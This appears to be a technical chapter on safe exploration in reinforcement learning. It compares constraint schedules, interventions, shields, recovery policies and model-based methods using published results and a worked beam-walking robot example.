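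A threshold can also be impossible to reach. If the robot never gets beyond 85%, the ceiling stays at 57, and the robot keeps using the quick gait because the penalty never rises enough to favour the slow one. In Bora's project, one test required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but the reference movement achieved only about 30% at half height. Bora recommends running the reference first to see what is possible, and recording how often the test holds the robot back, since a test that never does gives no information.

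Restarting training can also undo a schedule. In the same project, a speed curriculum had reached 1.7 metres per second but fell back to 1.0 at the next training stage because the saved files did not include the current level. It stayed there for 2,000 iterations. Engineers should save the current penalty with the robot's network, or a skilled robot may resume training with no penalty for falling. Bora's evidence comes from a single robot trained through several stages, but these errors are easy to check for in any project.

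### Loosening the limit

The engineer can do the same with a limit on cost. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) use a looser limit for training than for deployment and move gradually from the first to the second. They illustrate the problem with a small grid where an agent must cross at least five squares of cold river to reach a goal. The limit is five river squares, so the agent is allowed to walk straight across. CPO and PPO with a multiplier both failed to find this route and stayed at the start. Both found it when the limit started higher and came down.

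They tested three preset schedules, which differ in how much of the extra allowance remains halfway through training. A fourth schedule waits until the average return and cost change by less than 10% from one window of episodes to the next. If the agent is then within the current limit, the schedule sets a new limit slightly below the agent's actual cost. If the agent is stuck above the limit, it adds noise to the agent's policy. As printed, the formula lowers the limit by only a tiny amount each time, so most of the tightening has to come from the agent's own cost falling.

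The main experiments used a simulated car in three crowded Safety Gym tasks, with five runs per setting. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the deployment limit applied in full for the last 500,000. The table shows the increase in final return over training with the strict limit throughout, with ranges covering the three tasks.

| Schedule | Extra allowance left halfway | Gain for PPO with a multiplier | Gain for CPO |
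|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38% | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 50% | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 71% | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Based on performance | Varies | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The largest percentage gains probably reflect a very low return under the strict limit, but return improved in every task and with both algorithms. With or without the schedules, PPO with a multiplier met the final limit and CPO often exceeded it, so adding a schedule does not make up for an algorithm's failure to enforce its limit.

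The gains came with a higher cost during training, which was lowest with the exponential schedule and highest with the cosine one. On the beam, a linear schedule that starts at 0.5 falls per episode and ends at 0.01 allows 2,550 falls over 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 under a constant limit of 0.01. An engineer who can accept at most 500 falls would have to start at 0.09.

Shperberg and colleagues prove a bound on CPO's total cost that starts from this sum and adds a term for CPO's errors. The error term contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. With an update size $\delta$ of 0.01, and updates that change the expected cost in any state by at most 0.01, the error term comes to 14 falls per episode. The beam robot can fall only once per episode, so the bound doesn't help estimate how many robots the engineer will need.

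In a simulator, 2,550 falls may not matter. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal in a simulator that ran roughly a thousand times faster than real time. Each training session took at most eleven hours on a personal computer, and the finished controllers worked on the physical robot. They avoided training on the physical robot partly because a controller can behave suddenly and chaotically while it learns. A lenient start makes that period more dangerous, so it suits hardware only if each violation does little damage.

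### Extra room for updates that avoid danger

A more selective approach loosens the constraint only for certain updates. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, modify the way CPO predicts the cost of an update. Their method, ESB-CPO, adds the following amount to the estimated cost of a step taken after an episode has exceeded its limit:

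$$\frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{1-\alpha}\,V_c(s')$$

Here $V_c(s')$ is the expected future cost from the next state. The factor $\beta$ is 1 while the episode is within its limit and drops towards 0 as the excess grows. The factor $\alpha$ starts near 1 and declines during training. The added amount inflates the predicted reduction in cost when an update makes these unsafe steps less likely, which gives CPO more room to increase reward, and it tightens the constraint when an update makes them more likely.

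For an episode that is 50% over its limit, $\beta$ is about 0.54. The added amount is then 8.8 times the expected future cost when $\alpha$ is 0.95, 0.46 times when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 0.05 times when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The constraint therefore returns almost to its original form by the end of training.

Xu and colleagues compared ESB-CPO with CPO and two other constrained algorithms on four simulated robots. In every task, ESB-CPO's final return was about as high as the best of the other three or higher, and its final cost was within the limit or very close to it. The clearest case was a drone that had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. Early in training, ESB-CPO's return and cost on this task were close to those of an unconstrained algorithm, and its cost then fell to the limit.

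In another task, the researchers set the limit so high that it hardly restricted the robot. Some of the constrained algorithms still earned much less than the unconstrained one, while ESB-CPO eventually matched it. Constrained training can therefore make an agent too cautious even when the limit is loose. When the researchers removed the shrinking allowance in two of the tasks, return dropped considerably and cost fell slightly, which supports their explanation of the gains.

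However, ESB-CPO would have no effect on the beam robot. Until the robot falls, the episode is within its limit, so $\beta$ is 1 and the added amount is zero. A fall ends the episode, so there is no future cost to multiply. The method needs tasks that continue after the agent exceeds the limit, as they do in Safety Gym.

### Starting with the strictest limit

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do the opposite with Simmer, a method that starts with a limit stricter than the target and raises it. They had noticed that a lower limit usually led to a smaller burst of cost early in training, and they suggest that the agent can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe. Simmer also adds the remaining allowance to the agent's state, much as Jiang and colleagues do with accumulated cost.

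In Safety Gym, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and combined Simmer with the PID version of the multiplier. The table compares it with the PID version alone, at a constant limit of 25:

| Task | Final return, Simmer | Final return, constant limit | Cost per 1,000 training steps, Simmer | Cost per 1,000 training steps, constant limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
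| PointButton | 10.4 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| PointPush | 10.3 | 10.5 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| CarButton | 1.9 | 1.1 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| CarPush | 8.0 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

Training cost fell by 22% to 30%, with no consistent loss of return. But most of this reduction follows from the schedule. If each of the four limits applies for a quarter of the run, the average limit is 17.5 per 1,000-step episode. A robot that kept to the current limit would have about the cost shown for Simmer. The result is still useful if every collision causes damage, but it doesn't show that fewer episodes exceeded the target of 25.

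A test with a pendulum counted violations more directly. No episode was supposed to exceed the limit, and two automatic versions of Simmer lowered the limit again when violations occurred. Both exceeded the limit in fewer episodes than the same algorithm without a schedule. There was still an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment. They also acknowledge that Simmer needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. In the Safety Gym runs, the limit stayed at each level for more than 10 million steps.

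A strict start works only if the agent can make progress under the strict limit. Sootla and colleagues assume that every limit on the schedule leaves the task solvable. That assumption is plausible for a navigation robot that earns reward for each bit of progress. In the river grid, any limit below five squares would rule out every route to the goal. On the beam, a starting limit of one fall per thousand episodes would leave an untrained agent with almost no practice. A lenient start suits these last two tasks better, if the engineer can accept the violations.

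In the student project *Spend Smart, Learn Fast*, Rayan, de los Santos Verrijp and colleagues tried both strict-to-lenient and lenient-to-strict schedules with one algorithm. They conclude that starting strict generally works better, but their figures are less clear. In a dialogue task where the agent had to fill in a form, a linear schedule from strict to lenient had a return of 44.8 but exceeded 56% of the limits tested, while random limits had a return of 39.6 and exceeded 6%. The reverse schedule had a return of 38.6, also exceeded 6% of the limits, and had the lowest average cost.

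### Habits from the lenient period

A lenient start can also teach the agent a habit that it keeps when the rule tightens. Shperberg and colleagues show this in a second river grid, where the agent may enter at most one river square and a dry route leads around the water. CPO and PPO with a multiplier both found the dry route when trained under the strict limit from the start. With each of the three timetables, they learned to cross the water and kept crossing it after the limit tightened. The performance-based schedule found the dry route, possibly because it adds noise when an agent is stuck above the limit.

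In a driving task, Rayan and colleagues tested a schedule that moved quickly from lenient to strict limits. They attribute its low return to entrenched habits. But its policy also had the lowest average cost of all, so the low return looks more like a result of excessive caution than of an unsafe habit.

On the beam, a habit can persist because the robot has not practised the alternative enough. Suppose its quick gait succeeds 98% of the time and its slow gait only 70%. At a penalty of 91, the quick gait averages about 8 and the slow one about −22. A perfected slow gait would be slightly better than the quick one, but the robot would have to go through many penalised falls to perfect it. A higher penalty lowers the slow gait's average even further, and above 490 the robot does best by standing still.

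The robot loses much less by practising the slow gait early on. With no penalty, it scores about 4 less per attempt with the slow gait than with the quick one, compared with about 30 less at a penalty of 91. The engineer could therefore make the robot use the slow gait in some of its early episodes, so that it has a safe alternative when the penalty rises. Some of its balance may carry over from one gait to the other, which would reduce the practice it needs.

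## Stepping in before a violation happens

The beam robot could also practise in a harness that catches it whenever it tips over. If the penalty is 1 for a catch instead of 100 for a fall, an attempt at a 50% success rate averages 4.5 instead of −45, and the break-even success rate drops from 91% to 9%. A beginner that completes 30% of its crossings averages 2.3 per attempt, so it keeps practising, and nothing breaks. This kind of intervention replaces the accident with a mild event. It can move the agent to a safe state or overrule its action just before the accident.

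Where the harness puts the robot down also matters. If every catch sends the robot back to the start, the beginner reaches the far end in only 30% of its attempts. If the harness instead sets it upright where it stood one step earlier, the beginner crosses every time, so it practises the second half of the beam in every episode. It averages 1.3 catches per crossing and earns 8.7.

### Trigger states and resets

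In CISR, which Turchetta and colleagues proposed in 2020, each intervention consists of a set of *trigger states* and a rule for resetting the agent. On the beam, the trigger states might be all postures in which the robot leans more than eight degrees, and the reset stands it upright. A program called the teacher chooses which intervention applies at each stage of training. The agent doesn't know which states are triggers, and a reset has no direct effect on its reward.

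Each intervention comes with two limits. The expected number of unsafe events per episode may not exceed $\kappa_i$, and the expected number of resets may not exceed $\tau_i$. If $\kappa$ is the limit on unsafe events after training, when the help is gone, Turchetta and colleagues prove that every policy within both training limits also meets the final one, provided that

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa$$

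The proof compares an episode with help to one without it. The two are identical until the agent first enters a trigger state. After that, the agent without help can fail at most once, because a failure ends the episode. Its failures therefore can't outnumber the resets plus the failures that the intervention missed. If the harness never fails and the limit is one fall per hundred crossings, the robot is allowed at most one catch per hundred crossings. This rule is cautious because it counts every catch as a fall. If only one in five eight-degree leans would have ended in a fall, a robot at the limit would fall once in 500 crossings without the harness.

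Another proposition guarantees safety during training. It requires that the trigger states include every unsafe state and that no single action can lead from outside the trigger states to an unsafe state. The agent then always enters a trigger state before it can reach an unsafe one, whatever actions it takes. If a gust can topple an upright robot within one time step, the beam example doesn't meet the second requirement and the guarantee doesn't hold.

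The teacher needs no policy for the task and no knowledge of the reward, but whoever designs the triggers needs at least a rough idea of how quickly danger develops near them. A trigger that comes too late allows accidents, and one that comes too early keeps the robot from practising the postures it most needs to master.

### What the teacher learned

Turchetta and colleagues tested CISR in two simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with many patches of open water, and one move in five slips sideways. The agent receives a reward of 6 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every other move, including moves into the water. Two soft interventions, triggered one or two squares from the water, return the agent to its previous square and allow 0.1 resets per episode. A hard intervention, triggered one square from the water, returns the agent to the start and allows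 no resets.

| Training in Frozen Lake | Success without help | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77% | 3,076 |
| Soft reset, one square from water | 85% | 0 |
| Soft reset, two squares from water | 83% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Sequence learned by CISR | 96% | 0 |

The hard reset kept agents safe during training, but they did not explore enough to reach the goal and did not learn to stay safe without help. Their average return without help was −0.22, which corresponds to about 22 moves per episode. Agents trained with the best sequence needed about 39 moves on average, so the hard-reset agents' episodes probably ended early in the water. With soft resets, agents found the goal, but their progress levelled off because the resets let them recover from mistakes that would be final without help. The learned sequence began with a soft reset and switched to the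 hard one after the agent found the goal.

CISR learns such a sequence by training one agent after another. The teacher moves to the next intervention when the agent's return is above one threshold and its rate of resets beyond the allowance is below another. An optimisation program adjusts the thresholds and the order of the interventions based on each agent's final performance. In Frozen Lake, this took 30 agents. An earlier method that worked out a new sequence for each agent reached only 57% success.

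In the other environment, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land on a flat pad in rugged terrain without sensing its height above the ground. Both interventions stop the craft and move it when it leaves a funnel-shaped region above the pad, but one uses a narrow funnel and the other a wide one.

| Training in Lunar Lander | Successful landings without help | Failures in tests | Failures during training |
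|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Sequence learned by CISR | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |

Turchetta and colleagues describe the reduction in training failures as three orders of magnitude. The factor is about 770, which is close, but it leaves out failures by the agents that the teacher learned from. The program tried 14 sequences with ten agents each. If those 140 agents failed about as often as the ones that trained with a funnel, they had between 140 and 480 failures in total. Counting these failures makes the reduction smaller for the first agent trained with the finished sequence, but the total is still well below the 1,229 failures of a single agent without help.

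Later agents gain the full benefit, even if they differ from the earlier ones. With noisy position sensors, the same sequence led to 3 failures in training instead of 1,652. With a smaller network, it led to 2 instead of 1,368. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that a teacher could also learn in a simulator and then supervise a physical robot, but they did not try this.

The finished policies failed in 10.5% of test flights, compared with 7.9% for policies trained without help, so the large gain in safety applies only to training.

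The researchers also had to prevent stalling. The funnels made it hard for an untrained craft to land or crash, so the researchers ended episodes after 500 steps with a reward of −100. Without that penalty, hovering until time ran out might have been the best strategy for an unskilled craft.

### Shields computed from a model

A *shield* blocks or replaces individual actions, and a program can compute it before training starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield from a safety rule written in formal logic and a coarse model of everything the environment might do. The program treats these as a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent wins if it never violates the rule. It finds every state from which the agent can win whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent in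 those states.

Their example is a tank that holds up to 100 litres. Opening the valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres can flow in during those three seconds. An ordinary alarm at 99 litres would come too late. The game has only 602 states because it leaves out the heater and everything else that does not affect the rule.

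As long as the environment fits the model, the shield guarantees safety from the first training step. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it is also no stricter than necessary, because it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a violation. But a vague model is consistent with many environments. If the model of the beam includes gusts strong enough to topple the robot from any posture, the shield will block every step onto the beam, and the robot will stall no matter how the reward is changed.

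A model that is too optimistic is worse. If the valve could actually let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. The construction also counts the game as won once the agent observes something the model rules out, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. From then on, the shield permits every action, so such an observation is a reason to stop the machine.

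### Learning where the danger is

Modelling a robot that works from camera images is much harder than modelling a tank. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, instead learn the danger from recorded violations. Their method trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

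Here $c$ is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A task policy, trained only on the task reward, proposes each action. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, a separate *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce the risk, acts instead.

The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how early the recovery policy takes over. A fall that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has an estimated risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With a threshold of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, recovery can begin 11 steps before the fall. With a factor of 0.5, it can begin only one step before the fall, which may be too late for the robot to regain its balance.

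The recorded data has to contain violations, but it doesn't need to include any successes at the task. For example, a person could hold the robot and tip it off the beam a few dozen times under controlled conditions. The critic and the recovery policy learn from these records before the robot's first attempt and keep learning during training. A policy that is already safe could also serve as the recovery policy.

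Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five others in six simulated tasks, including moving an object without toppling its neighbours. They report that it traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. These figures are ratios, so a high value does not mean that violations were rare enough for any particular use.

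The method lacks a shield's guarantee because it works only if the critic is right and the recovery policy lowers the risk. If the critic underestimates a danger missing from the records, the robot falls. If it overestimates the risk of stepping onto the beam, the recovery policy keeps taking over and the robot rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate.

### A backup policy checked at every step

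*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines a learned recovery policy with a safety guarantee. Its method, PS2-RL, begins with a small region of states, such as hovering well below a ceiling, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. It then trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly from as many other states as possible.

After this first phase, the backup policy stays fixed and the task policy trains with an extra layer on its output. At every step, the layer simulates the backup policy forward in time and works out a set $K(x)$ of actions that keep a safe return possible from the current state $x$. It then executes the action in this set closest to the proposal $\pi(x)$:

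$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in K(x)} \lVert u' - \pi(x) \rVert^2$$

Nobody has to prove that the backup policy is good, because the simulation checks whether it works from the current state. A poor backup policy makes $K(x)$ smaller and the agent more cautious, but not less safe. However, the forward simulation requires the system's equations of motion, and the guarantee applies only to the system as those equations describe it. The backup policy also fails many times during training, so it has to be trained in a simulator.

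Both simulated test tasks reward the agent for following a path that breaks the safety rule. A vehicle has to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A drone has to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres under a ceiling at 3 metres. Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with several alternatives, including agents given a penalty of 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe region. They trained ten agents per method and tested each in 1,000 episodes. The table gives the typical distance from the path and the share of episodes without a violation.

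| Method | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Drone: error | Drone: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Multiplier, limit of zero | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

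The PS2-RL vehicle followed the path about as closely as the one with the small penalty and was at least as safe as the one with the large penalty. For the drone, the learned backup policy could return safely from 84% of the tested states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and it cut the error by more than half.

But the two penalties were a weak test of what a well-chosen penalty can do. At the widest point of the curve, a vehicle at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres from the path, which lowers its task reward by about 7.6 per step. Leaving the lane removes that loss and adds a penalty of only 1, so the low-penalty agent was right to leave. A penalty of 1,000 is about 130 times what was needed at that point. Yun and colleagues report no results for penalties in between, where an agent might have been both safe and less cautious.

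Their results also provide little evidence about stalling. The reward measured the distance from the path at every step, so the agents always had something to learn from. The drones trained with penalties started from a policy that could already fly the loop, which the researchers chose partly to avoid poor early exploration.

The extra computation is modest. Training on a single graphics processor took about four and a half hours for the vehicle and thirteen and a half for the drone. Once trained, the drone used 0.6 of the 20 milliseconds available for each decision. When the researchers added two walls beside the loop, the method remained safe in every test episode, but the position error rose from 0.59 to 0.74 metres.

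### Charging the agent for help

Yun and colleagues also took the drone policy that followed the path best and tested it with the layer switched off. Every test episode then broke the ceiling rule, by an average of 0.49 metres at the highest point. The loop peaks 0.5 metres above the ceiling, so the policy had learned to steer the drone along nearly the whole loop, and only the layer had kept it below the ceiling.

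This does no harm as long as the layer stays on. A drone trained with the layer was as safe as one that had it added only after training, and it followed the path more closely, with errors in position, speed and orientation 41% to 45% lower. But the beam robot won't have its harness on the job, so it has to learn to manage without it.

A charge of 1 for each catch is too small to make the robot choose the slow gait. With this charge, the quick gait, which tips over in 2% of crossings, averages 9.78, and the slow gait earns 8. The robot therefore leaves training with the quick gait and falls in 2% of its crossings. The slow gait averages more only if the charge is above 90, the same threshold as for a fall. But a charge of 91 from the beginning puts the break-even success rate back at 90%, and the beginner stalls.

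The harness lets training start with a small penalty, because the many early mistakes damage nothing, but the conflict between practice and caution remains. The engineer can set the penalty at 1 per catch at first and raise it past 90 as the robot improves. CISR achieves something similar by setting limits on resets, which its agents enforce with a multiplier, and by saving the strictest intervention for last.

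When a shield replaces an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either giving the agent a negative reward for the action it proposed or crediting that action with the reward the replacement earned. The negative reward discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making them. With the second option, unsafe proposals carry no penalty and can become part of the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay on after training in both cases.

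Thananjeyan and colleagues add no explicit penalty for triggering recovery. They train the task policy as if its own proposal had led to the outcome of the recovery action. Without this relabelling, the policy might propose the same unsafe action indefinitely, because it would never connect the proposal with what followed. Relabelling teaches the policy to avoid unsafe proposals if recovery slows it down or sets it back, but to trigger recovery if doing so helps with the task. For example, if a harness always set the beam robot down one step further along, the robot would learn to cross by leaning over ten times.

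A record of interventions also provides evidence about safety without risking an accident. If the robot makes 300 crossings without a catch, the upper bound on its catch rate is about 1%, the same bound that 300 crossings without a fall would put on its fall rate. The bound also applies to falls without the harness if every such fall would have triggered a catch and the harness doesn't steady the robot or otherwise change its gait.

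### Ending the episode at the first failure

The simplest intervention is to end the episode as soon as the agent violates a constraint. The agent then loses all the reward it could still have collected, so it has an incentive to avoid violations even without a penalty. *Recovery RL* relies on this rule.

The size of the loss depends on the agent's skill. Suppose an episode allows up to 50 crossings, each worth 10 with the quick gait or 8 with the slow one, and a fall ends it. A beginner robot with a 50% success rate can expect to earn only about 10 more at any point, so it loses about that much by falling. A skilled robot with 40 crossings to go would lose more than 270. The effective penalty therefore grows as the robot improves, and nobody has to design a schedule for it. An attempt can't earn less than standing still, which earns nothing, so no robot has a reason to stop trying.

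The loss is large enough to make a skilled robot careful only if the episode is long enough. The slow gait is the better choice when a fall would forfeit more than 90 in future reward, which is the case as long as at least eleven more crossings would follow the current one. In the last eleven crossings, a fall would forfeit too little future reward, so the robot does better with the quick gait. In the original task, with one crossing per episode, it would always use the quick gait.

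The backup policy in PS2-RL learns in this way. It earns $\beta^N$ for reaching the safe region in $N$ steps, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1, and nothing if it fails. For the drone, $\beta$ is 0.99, so arriving after 50 steps earns 0.61 and arriving after 100 earns 0.37. Failure carries no penalty that would discourage the first attempts, and the policy learns to return both safely and quickly.

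When every step has a negative reward, a robot can lose less by ending the episode early, as the beam robot did when it jumped off to stop losing 1 per step. If the reward is −0.1 on each of 100 time steps, standing still totals −10 and falling on the first step only −0.1, so the robot learns to fail quickly even without a large penalty to avoid. A reward for crossing may not prevent this. Suppose a crossing takes 40 steps and earns a reward of 10, and a typical fall comes after 20 steps. Trying to cross is then better than falling at once only if the robot succeeds more than 24% of the time. The task rewards in the tracking tasks of Yun and colleagues are also never positive, but the episodes have a fixed length, so the agent can't end them early by leaving the safe region.

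A modest penalty is enough to remove the incentive to fall on purpose. If a fall also incurs the penalties for the steps it skips, the robot's total reward is −10 whenever it falls, the same as for standing still. A successful crossing gives a total reward of 6 after subtracting the penalties for its 40 steps. Any chance of success then makes attempting the crossing better than falling on purpose or standing still.

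## Starting from a safe policy, recorded data or a learned model

A harness makes the robot's early mistakes harmless, but the robot can also avoid many of them by learning part of the task before its first live attempt. If it starts with a 95% success rate, crossing is already better than standing still, even with a penalty of 100 for a fall. The robot can learn in advance how to do the task, what is dangerous, or both.

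### What each source transfers

The simplest source is a set of demonstrations. In *behaviour cloning*, a person steers the robot across the beam a few hundred times, and a network learns to choose the action that the person chose in each posture. The network learns the task, but it learns about danger only indirectly, because it avoids what the person avoided without estimating what would happen otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes cloning as safe but unable to improve, in an example where most of the data came from a cautious policy. With worse data, cloning can be unsafe. If a fifth of the recorded crossings end in a fall, a faithful copy will fall about as often.

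*Offline reinforcement learning* also uses recorded data, but the recordings include rewards and costs. The algorithm can learn from these which actions worked, and it can combine the good first half of one crossing with the good second half of another. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which limits both the expected cost and how far the new policy may depart from the one that produced the data. The second limit is necessary because the algorithm can't test its guesses about actions that aren't in the data. Offline learning can transfer both skill and knowledge of danger if the data include both safe and unsafe episodes.

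Pretraining in a simulator can let the robot fall as many times as it needs to learn what is dangerous. That knowledge transfers to the real robot, along with knowledge of how to do the task if the simulator includes the task.

A *learned model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It usually starts untrained and learns from live data, so it can't prevent the first accidents. But it lets the robot practise thousands of simulated crossings for each real one, so the robot learns both the task and its dangers.

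### Falling only in simulation

SMBPO is the 2021 method for which Thomas and colleagues derived their penalty for delayed harm. After each live episode, it retrains a group of models. It picks states that the robot has visited and simulates ten steps ahead from each under the current policy. If a simulated robot reaches a state that the engineer has marked as unsafe, it receives the penalty, and the policy learns from this failure much as it would from a real one. Simulating only ten steps keeps the models' errors from building up.

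In tests on four simulated robots, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as several model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations. But it collects its first data with a random policy, so the robot still has some real accidents at the start. A simulated fall also has the same penalty as a real one, so the break-even success rate does not change, and a robot that has stopped trying to cross will also stop in the simulated episodes. The robot does get far more practice from each real fall before it stops trying.

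The theory behind SMBPO uses the worst prediction among the models. Thomas and colleagues used the average instead, because it worked better in practice. They suspect that the worst case was too conservative and harmed exploration.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made this caution adjustable. Their method, CAP, adds the model's uncertainty to its predicted cost:

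$$c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is larger for actions whose results the model cannot predict reliably, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the model predicts a fall in 0.5% of crossings with a new gait, and $u$ adds up to 0.02 over a crossing. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, the total is 0.007, which is within the limit of 0.01. With $\kappa$ at 1, the total is 0.025, which exceeds the limit, so the robot is not allowed to use the gait.

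For tasks with a finite number of states, Ma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough $u$ keeps every policy within the limit throughout training. But the required value is impractical. In a grid of 64 squares with four actions, at 95% confidence and over 30 rounds of training, the robot would have to try every action in every square about 10,700 times before $u$ dropped to 0.1. That is about 2.7 million moves, compared with the 15,000 they used for 30 rounds of training in their 64-square grid world.

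CAP therefore adjusts $\kappa$ during training, raising it when the latest policy's cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In 100 random grid worlds, this version never violated the limit, while every fixed value of $\kappa$ led to some violations.

The researchers also tested fixed values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 in two harder tasks. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner had to stay below a speed limit, and in Car-Racing, a car had to drive from images without ever skidding. Values of 0 and 0.1 led to high costs and many violations in both tasks. A value of 10 often prevented the agent from learning to earn any reward. The adaptive version achieved the best balance. The table compares it with two constrained algorithms that use no model, PPO with a multiplier and FOCOPS.

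| Task | Method | Training steps | Return | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | PPO with a multiplier | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah (limit 152) | FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| Car-Racing (limit 0) | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| Car-Racing (limit 0) | PPO with a multiplier | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |
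| Car-Racing (limit 0) | FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |

In HalfCheetah, CAP matched the return of PPO with a multiplier after a tenth of the training and with very few violations. Car-Racing was harder. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so CAP exceeded the limit in nearly half of its 200 episodes. PPO with a multiplier had all its violations in the first 200,000 steps and ended with a lower return than a random driver's 3.9, so it appears to have stalled. CAP's rule for adjusting $\kappa$ is also risky when the limit is zero, because cost can never be below the limit, so $\kappa$ can never decrease.

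### Learning about danger before the task

An agent can learn which situations are dangerous before it is given a task. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent collide freely with a moving obstacle in a small practice grid. They then trained a classifier to recognise situations from which the agent might collide within two moves. In three larger grids, whenever the classifier flagged such a situation, a hand-written policy took over and made the agent wait or move out of the obstacle's path.

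With Q-learning, collisions fell from 13–29% of training episodes to 3–6%, and the agents reached the goal more often. Part of the improvement may come from the waiting action, which only the hand-written policy could use. The classifier was right 92% of the time, and in the hardest grid the protected agent still had about 124 collisions in 2,000 episodes. Entezami and colleagues caution against relying on such a classifier alone in highly sensitive fields such as medicine.

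In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues first train a policy, the *guide*, in a controlled environment that includes the safety cost but not the task. The guide earns reward for the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to explore widely while staying within the safety limit. Once the task is known, a second policy, the *student*, learns to do it with the guide's help.

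The student earns extra reward for actions that the guide would be likely to take. The weight on this reward is the multiplier on cost, so the guide's influence is strong while the student is unsafe and fades as it becomes safe. The guide can also take control. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unit of cost and acts until the episode ends. This switch would come too late on the beam, where the first unit of cost is a fall, but it suits tasks in which the limit allows several minor contacts.

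Yang and colleagues tested the method in three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten runs each. Only this method and EGPO, which had help from an expert already trained on the target task, stayed within the limit throughout training. Training was also safe when only the guide collected data, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. When only the student collected data, it violated the limit early on. The student needs to learn from its own behaviour, and the guide makes this less dangerous.

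These results exclude violations during the guide's own training. That is reasonable if the guide learns in a simulator, and one guide can then help with many tasks. The guide is guaranteed to remain safe in the new task only if actions have the same safety consequences there as in the controlled environment.

### Widening the set of safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with at least one safe policy and gradually finds more. It uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and treats a policy as safe only if its expected cost is within the limit for every version of the environment that fits the data. At first, the agent ignores the task reward and chooses the safe policy that leads to the states where the model is least certain. The new data rule out some versions of the environment, so more policies count as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent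 starts to pursue the task reward.

On the beam, the robot might begin with a slow gait and try slightly longer steps until the model can predict them well. If these intermediate gaits earned less reward than the slow one, a robot that pursued only reward would have no reason to try them, and it would never gather the evidence that the quick gait is safe.

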